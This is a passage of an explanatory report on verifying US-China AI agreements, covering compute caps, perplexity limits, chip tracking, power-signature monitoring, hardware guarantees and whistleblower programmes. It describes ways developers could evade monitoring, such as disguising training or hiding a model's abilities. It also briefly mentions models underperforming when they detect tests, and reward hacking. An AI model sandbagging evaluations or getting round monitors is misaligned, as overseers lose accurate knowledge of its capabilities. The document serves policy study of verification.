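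Those who claimed Iraq was hiding weapons were wrong, but they had a point that finding nothing can be weak evidence that nothing is there. If officials put the chance of a hidden data centre at 0.3, and their search would find such a site only one time in ten, finding nothing lowers the chance to just 0.28. A search that would find the site eight times in ten lowers it to 0.08 when it finds nothing.

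### Why compute is easiest to observe

Training a model takes data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, which people can easily move and hide. Compute requires chips, which are physical objects. Only a few firms can make the most advanced chips, and a large cluster needs so much electricity and cooling that satellites and power companies can detect it. Many proposals for international agreements therefore rely on counting chips or capping the number of operations used to train one model.

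Evidence from Anthropic's chief science officer casts doubt on how much a cap on training compute would achieve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reported that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations, so most of the year's Claude models would fall outside the definition. Public estimates of the compute used had typically been too high. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

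A fixed cap on compute restricts developers less as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year, so developers need only about a sixth of the compute to reach the same result a year later. The table applies that rate to a cap of 10²⁶ operations. Its last column assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100 achieves in practice.

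| Years after the cap begins | Operations that today's methods would need to match a run at the cap | Chips needed to match today's 10²⁶ run in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | 32,000 |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 5,400 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 900 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10²⁸ | 150 |

Governments would have to lower the limit by about 14 per cent every month to keep it just as strict. Hidden sites also become easier to build. Including cooling, 32,000 such chips draw roughly 45 megawatts, which is hard to conceal, but 900 draw just over one megawatt and would fit in an ordinary commercial building.

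The sixfold rate may not continue under a cap. Some improvements save more compute in larger models, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, so developers restricted to smaller runs would benefit less. Developers also need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A cap on all the compute a company may use for research would slow those experiments, which a cap on single training runs would not affect. But to enforce the broader cap, an inspector would have to separate research from other work, which Westover and Sheffield found difficult.

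Kaplan's figures alarmed some supporters of agreements based on compute. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted that the total included reinforcement learning and feared that unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, if they were not already. Vladimir Nesov replied that Kaplan was describing most models, so the strongest might have used more compute. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. If so, matching Fable 5 would still take 10²⁶ operations, or 32,000 chips for three months. The reply is reasonable for now, but at the rate in the table, 5,400 chips would be enough a year later.

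### Measuring what models can do

Governments could instead limit capability itself. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale, but each score has a range of uncertainty, which matters near a limit. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 161.7, with a range from 159.0 to 164.9, and Claude Fable 5 a score of 162.5, with a range that starts at 159.3. If an agreement set the limit at 160, nobody could be sure that either model had crossed it.

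Tests can also lack tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models precisely. METR estimates the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a human. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. The range was wide because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks available. METR has since added harder tasks, but *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

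A limit would make these measurements even less reliable, because it would reverse the developer's incentives. Companies normally try to get high scores, but a company close to a legal limit would want a low one, and could get it by testing its model with poor instructions or without its usual tools. Models that can tell when they are being tested might also perform below their ability. And developers can run these tests only after training, when a model that exceeds the limit would already exist.

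### Perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers track how well a model predicts text at the end of pretraining, before most of these problems arise. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the text, and lower is better. If the model gave a probability of 1/2 to the token that actually came next and 1/8 to the one after that, its perplexity over the two would be 4, as if it had been guessing each time among four equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, also called pretraining loss, which here is about 1.39.

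By this measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. When OpenAI reached about 0.76, its models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects more new abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on limits that none will cross until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a compute cap, a perplexity limit does not loosen when algorithms improve, because it applies to the result of pretraining, regardless of how much compute was used.

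Comparing two companies' scores is difficult, partly because they use different texts. OpenAI tests its models on its internal code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose. Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 bytes equally well, with a total loss of 240. If one company divides the passage into 300 tokens, its average loss per token is 0.8. If the other divides it into 250, its average is 0.96, and its model looks much worse. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes instead would remove this difference, and Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has suggested doing so.

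Microsoft is the exception for now. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission and the same tokens, and got 0.819. Kaplan then published Anthropic's loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its own. Three competitors had each disclosed something sensitive, much as in Osgood's strategy of reciprocated steps.

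Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could easily assemble a shared test. They worry more that developers would cheat on it. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Any text containing a Z would give it infinite perplexity, so the model would appear extremely weak. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones, they would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

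Perplexity also does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning. The figures below come from Kaplan's post, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index is Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

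A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was far more capable. Three successive Claude Sonnet models rose from 130 to 140 on the capability index with almost no change in loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that the index scores come from different test settings, but this probably doesn't explain all of the 12-point gap between o3 and GPT-4.5. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to pursue high scores rather than do the intended task.

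Larsen and colleagues raise another problem with most limits. If companies keep discovering better methods that they are not allowed to use, a company that broke the agreement could advance very quickly by using the accumulated methods, and a spy who stole them could help another country do the same. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, because the delay is valuable in itself and governments might lift the limit gradually. They would also like to restrict research on pretraining algorithms, though such research is among the hardest activities for an outsider to observe.

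Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up research. Pachocki also wanted other measurements alongside perplexity, so the two companies disagree less than their exchange suggests. Using several measures makes cheating harder, but each added measure requires inspectors to see more of the company's work.

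### What inspection gives away

More access does not automatically make an agreement easier to reach. Coe and Vaynman analyse a model in which one state may secretly develop a forbidden weapon and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that the secret work succeeds in a given period, and τ the chance that the monitor detects work that has not yet succeeded. Let *k* be the cost of the work, *G* what success would be worth to the cheat compared with being punished, and *S* what both states together gain from having an agreement. *S* is the most that the monitor can offer as a reward for compliance. If we ignore the small discount for waiting one period, the agreement can deter cheating when

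[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*.

With invented values of *S* = 10, *G* = 30 and *k* = 1, and a 20 per cent chance of success in each period, the monitor must detect at least 37.5 per cent of unfinished secret work. If faster research raises the chance of success to 30 per cent, the minimum rises to 71 per cent. Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their model assumes that success becomes public at once, as it might with a bomb test. An AI model trained in secret could stay hidden, which would make the requirement stricter.

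An agreement must also meet a security requirement. Inspectors must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by using the information to win a war or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. The two requirements together form the transparency-security trade-off, and an agreement is possible only if some level of access satisfies both. Without this trade-off, the states could always reach an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat, because the inspected state could give inspectors full access.

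Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had little left to hide, because its leaders believed the United States would use the inspectors' findings to help overthrow Saddam. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses. The great powers did limit large warships, because spies could count them without anyone's permission. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit, since they are not large physical objects and look like civilian software.

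They also argue that the trade-off is worst when the activity being limited happens alongside other secrets. Three kinds of secret make this a serious problem for AI.

Limits on AI are hard to check partly because an inspector who can examine a model's weights may be able to copy them. Anyone with a copy would have the model without paying for its training. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated clusters to make theft harder. Each inspector's laptop or network connection would weaken that protection.

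Training methods are even easier to carry away, because an inspector can remember them. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing the causes would reveal commercial secrets and risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic has invited evaluators in and publicly supports a slowdown. If it still cannot share this evidence with readers in its own country, it is unlikely to show it to Chinese inspectors. Its reluctance isn't only selfish, because a leaked method could speed up developers who haven't agreed to any limits.

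Military uses of AI may be the hardest to inspect. A data centre might serve ordinary customers and an intelligence agency on the same day, and a record of its work could reveal when the agency was busy and how much computing it needed. Governments could exempt military sites, but a state that wanted to cheat would then know where to hide forbidden work. Inspections might also expose a state's weaknesses, as Britain feared they would expose its own. American inspectors in China could learn how well domestic chips perform and how many smuggled ones are in use, which could help the United States tighten its export controls.

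The trade-off may not be equally severe for both countries. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky for a state with a free press, where civilian firms own the relevant sites and outsiders already know a lot. By that reasoning, the United States could open its data centres with less risk than China could. China might therefore see an agreement that gave both sides equal access as one-sided, even if the United States considered it fair.

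### Asking narrower questions

Inspectors can sometimes check a limit without seeing the developer's secrets. They could check whether any single run had exceeded an agreed amount of compute without asking what the run was for. A developer could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its model, a short code that changes whenever the file does but can't be used to reconstruct it. Evaluators could later use it to confirm that they had tested the right model. They could also run a confidential test inside the developer's building and leave with only the score. METR's report partly achieved this kind of check, since the public learned roughly how fast Anthropic was moving without learning its methods.

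Nuclear scientists faced the same problem with warheads, whose designs are secret. Around 2000, American, Russian and international specialists built prototype instruments to measure a sealed container and show only whether its contents met an agreed description. No arms control treaty has used one. Each side had reason to distrust the instrument, because the host could rig it to give a false answer and the inspectors could hide a recorder inside. Privacy-preserving checks on AI would also need chips and software that both governments trusted, even though the chips would probably come from one side.

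A developer can also evade a narrow question. If inspectors ask only about single runs, the developer can split its training across several. If they ask only for a perplexity score, they cannot catch the trick with the letter Z. Each question that closes such a gap also reveals more of what the developer wants to protect.

Stricter limits can be harder to check. Coe and Vaynman note that a state skilled in nuclear technology needs closer monitoring under a total ban than under a limit of a hundred weapons, because a few secret bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. A ban on all AI training would similarly make even a small hidden project valuable. If both countries could instead train up to a level their developers had already reached, a hidden run would have to be large to bring much advantage, so inspectors could ask fewer questions.

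## Which cooperative arrangements can be checked, and how well?

How closely inspectors have to look depends partly on how often they must catch a cheat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government would gain 10 from a secret training run if nobody discovered it and lose 5 if somebody did. If *d* is the chance of discovery, cheating brings an expected

10(1 − *d*) − 5*d*,

which is negative only when *d* is above two-thirds. A penalty of 20 would bring the required chance down to one-third, but a government may doubt that anyone would impose so large a penalty.

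In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six layers of checks, because nobody has shown that any single tool would catch a well-resourced state breaking an agreement two-thirds of the time. They drew on earlier research and 18 expert interviews, and considered rules for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three layers are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies and interviews with staff. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start fairly soon, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical ones until researchers make much more progress.

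### Counting chips and finding hidden ones

Inspectors have to know where AI chips are before they can check what the chips are doing. Chip accounting combines factory output, sales records and owners' declarations into a register that links each chip to an owner and a site. The register can show whether enough chips are missing to train a forbidden model. New chips are easier to account for than existing ones because few companies can make them or the parts and machines they require. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors would also need access to China's chip factories.

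Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI linked 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but located sites holding only 15 per cent of the total. It used public sources and looked only for large, visible data centres, so governments with access to sales and electricity records should do better. But 32,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, and that is less than 1 per cent of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI did not link to a particular company.

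Satellites can help find the largest sites, mainly by spotting cooling equipment. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, they are reliable for sites above about 10 megawatts, which is enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips. If algorithms keep improving at the rate assumed earlier, the same run will need only 5,400 chips a year from now, and a site of that size might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden chips will be the first part of verification to fail as training needs less compute.

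*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings. It also describes chips that could report their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which shows the farthest away the chip could be. Inspectors would not have to enter the building, but the chip would need a secret key that its owner could not extract. Existing chips may not protect such a key well enough against a state.

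### Visiting data centres

An inspector inside a data centre can compare its chips with the register and install cameras to check that none leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such visits as deployable now, although they take a lot of labour and leave gaps between visits. The most demanding kind of audit is not yet feasible. It would combine short-notice visits, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception.

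A forbidden training run can begin and end between visits. If the run lasts 90 days and an inspector who is present will always recognise it, one surprise visit on a random day of the year has a 25 per cent chance of catching it. Four such visits have a 68 per cent chance, just above the two-thirds needed in the example. If the run lasts only two weeks, inspectors would need 29 visits a year to reach two-thirds, and it might be just as practical to station them on site permanently, as America's nuclear regulator has done at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

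Inspectors need a different right of access for sites that a country has not declared. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which may not refuse. No member has used this right, as Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*. A government that demanded an inspection and found nothing would embarrass itself and invite a demand in return. A similar right for AI might therefore also go unused unless some inspections were routine.

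### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors check declared workloads against the developer's record of which jobs each chip ran. They re-run a sample of the jobs to see whether the results match, then add up the recorded time to see whether the chips had enough left over for a hidden run. Scher and Thiergart call this "compute accounting". The re-runs need a data centre that both sides trust with the developer's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart describe as difficult to arrange.

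Power meters could provide an independent check on the total, because the operator's software cannot change what an outside meter measures. But some operations take much more energy than others. An operator could run its declared jobs efficiently and spend the energy it saves on secret ones. If we ignore overheads such as cooling, the most hidden work a meter could miss, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

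*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) / *c*,

where *h* is the share of capacity that the declared jobs use, *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the highest and lowest plausible energy costs of a declared operation, and *c* is the lowest energy cost of a hidden one. If *h* is 0.5, a declared operation costs between 1 and 1.4 units of energy, and a hidden one costs 0.8, an operator could hide work worth a quarter of the machine's capacity.

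Measurements on real chips gave a worse result. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia's A100 and found that, in the worst case, even a perfect power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden jobs may use a faster, less precise number format than the declared ones. This is a cautious upper limit, but one schedule they tested hid at least 41 per cent. The limit fell to 5.9 per cent when they assumed that inspectors could also re-run the declared work and impose further restrictions. If that held for newer chips, a cluster of 100,000 could still hide the work of 5,900, more than the 5,400 that might be enough for a large run in a year's time.

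Inspectors can learn more from the pattern of a chip's power use than from the total. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of program. Their software distinguished training, ordinary model use and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

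Gargiulo and Kulp also disguised training in four ways and tested software on each disguise after it had learned from the others. The software caught three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time and the fourth between 48 and 88 per cent. Adding a test for the moment when training updates the model raised the figure for the fourth to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. A run that would normally take 90 days would therefore take between 125 and 293, which would give inspectors more time to find it and make it less worthwhile to attempt.

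Chips also measure their own activity. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used these readings to detect training across nine types of chip. Their method was about 98 per cent accurate overall but detected the most difficult disguise only 43 per cent of the time. It needs no extra equipment, but the operator's software reports the readings and could replace them with old ones.

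In a test published in November, Kimpson (2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*) avoided the need to anticipate disguises by recording the patterns of permitted jobs on one H200 and raising an alarm whenever the chip did anything else. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among ordinary model use, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, monitors on 100,000 chips would raise more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore most of these and look for many chips raising alarms at the same time, as would happen during a large training run.

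The method depends on the quality of its recording of permitted work. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors make the recording, the monitor may later miss hidden training. Kimpson therefore recommends supervising the recording and regularly testing the monitor with training that inspectors know about. The experiment was also limited to a model with 168 million parameters on one chip, whereas frontier developers train far larger models on thousands of chips.

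Other researchers would monitor whole clusters. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the connection between a cluster and the outside world, which gives inspectors one place to watch instead of thousands. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still send answers to customers but could not exchange data with the other groups fast enough to train efficiently with them. This needs only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code. However, it blocks all large training runs, so it suits a temporary halt better than a limit that lets some training continue.

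### Building the checks into hardware

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would seal a second processor into a tamper-resistant enclosure with each AI chip. The second processor would monitor the chip's work and could prove to outsiders that the chip followed an agreed rule, without revealing the job. It could also be set to block forbidden jobs automatically. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses what rival states would need before they could trust such devices.

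Each side would worry that the other had built a secret weakness into the device. Some people suspect that the NSA did this to two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc supply its own processor and that the device lock unless the two processors agree. The blocs could also build one enclosure each and put one inside the other.

Inspectors would also have to watch the factories. If they closely examine one device in a thousand, and 1,000 devices have been tampered with, their chance of examining at least one of the 1,000 is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. If only 100 have been tampered with, the chance is under 10 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a large secret training run, which needs thousands of chips, but a weak one against model theft, which may need only one compromised device.

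In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips. Progress has been slower. IFP, a Washington think tank, wrote in 2026 that no technical method of AI verification was mature and that barely 50 people worldwide were working on such methods.

Aarne and Petrie also ask how well such devices would have to work for an agreement to last. They give continued cooperation a value of 1. Let *V* be the value of winning an AI race, *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *w* the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win. Breaking it doesn't pay if

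*V*(1 − *c*)*w* < 1.

If the value of winning, *V*, is 1.5 and *c* is 0.1, the agreement holds as long as *w* is below 0.74. Quick detection keeps *w* near one half by letting the other side respond before the cheater has built up much of a lead. If *V* is 2, however, *w* must stay below 0.56, and even a small head start could make cheating worthwhile. The model also assumes that losing the race is no better than a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic and may make cheating look less attractive than it is.

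Devices that block forbidden computing jobs make cheating harder than devices that only report them, but a state that found a way around the blocks could quickly gain a lead while its rival's chips were still restricted.

### Spies and whistleblowers

Intelligence agencies can look for hidden projects without the other side's permission. They can follow chip purchases, intercept communications, recruit informants and notice when well-known researchers suddenly change their habits. Arms control treaties from the 1970s onwards protected some monitoring of this kind by forbidding each side to interfere with the other's satellites and similar systems. IFP expects intelligence agencies to do much of the verification if governments reach an agreement before the technical tools for it are ready. But an agency often can't show its evidence to other countries without exposing its sources, so a government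 that accuses a rival may not be able to prove its case.

People who work on a secret project know its purpose, which power sensors cannot detect. A whistleblower programme needs a secure way to report, protection against retaliation and preferably a reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests that an AI programme could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

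If each of 200 people on a secret project had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one would do so. This estimate is too optimistic, because a government can select loyal staff, tell each of them very little and punish their relatives. The Soviet Union kept the scale of its biological weapons programme secret until Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its scientists, defected. Secret AI projects may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the research, and with 20 people the calculated chance falls to 18 per cent.

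### When several weak checks are enough

Suppose three checks each detect 40 per cent of violations. No single check would deter the government in the opening example. If the checks fail independently, all three miss a violation with probability 0.6³, or 0.216, so together they detect about 78 per cent of violations, which is enough to deter that government.

Three checks that each catch 40 per cent of violations would together catch 78.4 per cent if they failed independently, but the figure may stay near 40 per cent if all three rely on the same chip register. For example, counting chips, visiting declared sites and querying chips for their location would all miss a cluster that never entered the register. If *x* is the chance that the register is false in a way that defeats every check, and the checks otherwise fail independently, together they catch 0.784(1 − *x*) of violations. This is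 above two-thirds only if *x* is below 15 per cent. Combining tools that have little in common, such as a chip register, power sensors and a whistleblower programme, is therefore better than adding a third way of using the register.

More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check wrongly accuses an honest country 5 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent checks will do so 14 per cent of the time. If officials initially put the chance that a rival is cheating at 10 per cent, an alarm from at least one of the three should raise their estimate only to 38 per cent. An agreement therefore needs a procedure for investigating alarms before anyone imposes a penalty. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads inspectors to ask questions and may have an innocent explanation.

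### Seven arrangements compared

The table applies these tools to seven arrangements that the United States and China have discussed or might consider.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can observe | Who could check it | What could stay hidden | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident notification | When a warning arrives and whether it matches the victim's records | The affected country and company | Incidents that no outsider noticed | Yes, through existing contacts |
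| Exchange of test methods | The tests and whether they work as described | Technical staff on both sides | Better tests and all results | Yes |
| Joint model testing | Scores on agreed tests | Testers from both countries | Stronger models that nobody submits, and abilities the tests miss | Yes for openly published models, barely for secret ones |
| A delayed training run | Activity at named clusters | Embedded evaluators, or foreign inspectors if admitted | Work elsewhere and small experiments | Partly for one company, barely between states |
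| A compute cap | Chip numbers, power use and samples of declared jobs | A joint inspectorate and intelligence agencies | Unregistered clusters and disguised jobs | Only in crude forms, such as switching clusters off |
| Limits on using AI to build AI | Code, experiment records and use of internal models | Resident auditors and automated code review | Small clusters and research under another name | Partly inside willing companies, not between states |
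| Human control of nuclear launch | Official doctrine and public statements | Nobody outside the chain of command | Automated steps and blind reliance on machine advice | As a promise only |

Incident notification comes first partly because the victim of an incident can often check it without entering the other country. According to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), the two governments had still not made their agreed channel operational by mid-November 2026 and were relying largely on direct contact between senior officials.

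An exchange of test methods is easy to check because each side can try out what it receives. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent expected such an exchange to include ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command". A government can still share a good test without disclosing how badly its own models did on it.

Joint testing would reveal more, but testers have to know that they have the right model, that neither side can steal from the other, and that the tests measure something important. Some Nvidia chips can already run code that both parties have approved without revealing either party's secrets to the other, though Scher and Thiergart doubt that these protections would withstand a determined state. The two countries could start by testing models whose weights are already public, which would give their experts practice in working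 together without putting any secret model at risk.

A complete shutdown of a known cluster is much easier to verify than a limit on how it is used, because inspectors can cut the power and watch the switch. Governments that wanted a compute cap before better verification tools were ready might have to shut clusters down, which would greatly harm ordinary customers.

Limits on using AI to build AI are harder to check because the research can require so few chips. Scher cites an estimate that developers could have produced about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known technique would find every cluster of that size. However, a secret laboratory that invented a better method would still need a large cluster to make full use of it. Scher therefore suggests that inspectors check the code of training runs on monitored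 clusters for undeclared methods. An AI system could review the code and report only whether it had found a violation, if both sides were confident that nobody could trick it.

A promise to keep nuclear launch under human control is the hardest in the table to check, though it may be among the most credible. An inspector who understood a country's command system well enough to confirm human control might also learn how to disable the system.

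### Verification as an early signal

Governments and companies could begin building verification tools before they agree on any limits. This early investment can itself be a costly signal, especially if it makes the sender's own activities easier to inspect. It is a reducible cost, in the terms used earlier, because a cooperator expects to benefit from the agreement that verification makes possible, which offsets some of what it spends. An exploiter that never means to accept inspection wastes its money and makes its own cheating easier to catch.

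Funding verification tools would not, by itself, reveal much about whether a developer or state intends to cooperate. IFP estimates that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, which is trivial for a government or a frontier developer. A party that planned to exploit its rival's cooperation might also pay for tools to watch that rival. IFP points to Project Vela, through which the Pentagon developed ways to detect Soviet nuclear tests. Vela helped the United States trust a test ban, but gave the Soviet Union no evidence about American intentions. Gorbachev sent a stronger signal when he let American seismologists into the Soviet Union.

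Suppose the official in Beijing thinks that 60 per cent of cooperators and 50 per cent of exploiters would fund research into verification. Learning that Washington has funded this research raises the official's estimate of the probability that Washington is a cooperator from 0.4 to 0.44. Suppose the official also thinks that 30 per cent of cooperators but only 5 per cent of exploiters would fit sensors in one of their own large data centres and invite Chinese engineers to test them. Such an invitation would raise the estimate from 0.4 to 0.8. None of the three summits in 2026 produced a public offer of this kind.

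IFP's proposals would partly address the problem of verification. IFP wants the US government to work with industry on a data centre whose activities outsiders can verify, and to hold a competition in which teams make mock agreements and win prizes for breaking them without being caught. It also recommends using the US-China dialogue to prepare verification measures. But IFP also calls for tighter controls on chips and more intelligence about foreign AI projects, partly to extend the American lead. A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the United States would use the new verification tools mainly to watch China.

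A government that dislikes limits could also use research as an excuse for delay, funding better sensors for years and insisting that no agreement is possible until they are perfect. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. A government's willingness to accept some crude inspections in the meantime is therefore better evidence of its intentions than its research budget.

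### Could inspectors be spies?

Governments have good reason to fear that inspections would be used for espionage, and the verification tools could add to the danger. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research in which outsiders used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and weights. A sensor that detects forbidden training might therefore also help a rival copy the model. A register of every large cluster would be useful to a government planning sabotage. A programme that encourages Chinese engineers to report to foreign inspectors would look to Beijing much like a programme for recruiting spies.

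Designers can reduce these risks by collecting less data. Gargiulo and Kulp's software worked nearly as well after they cut the number of measurements per second by a factor of 256, so inspectors may be able to use a much cruder sensor. Someone would still have to test whether that sensor leaked secrets. The measurements could stay inside the building, with only an alarm or an all-clear going to the other country. IFP describes a similar role for an AI inspector, which would examine confidential files, answer one agreed question and then erase its memory. Whistleblowers could report to an international body instead of a foreign government, though the Chinese government might see little difference between the two.

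Less intrusive tools would also make a refusal more informative. If half of cooperators and 90 per cent of exploiters would turn away inspectors who could read their code, a refusal would lower the official's estimate that a developer is a cooperator only from 0.4 to 0.27, because many cooperators would also refuse. If a sealed sensor revealed so little that only 10 per cent of cooperators but 80 per cent of exploiters would reject it, a refusal would lower the estimate from 0.4 to 0.08.
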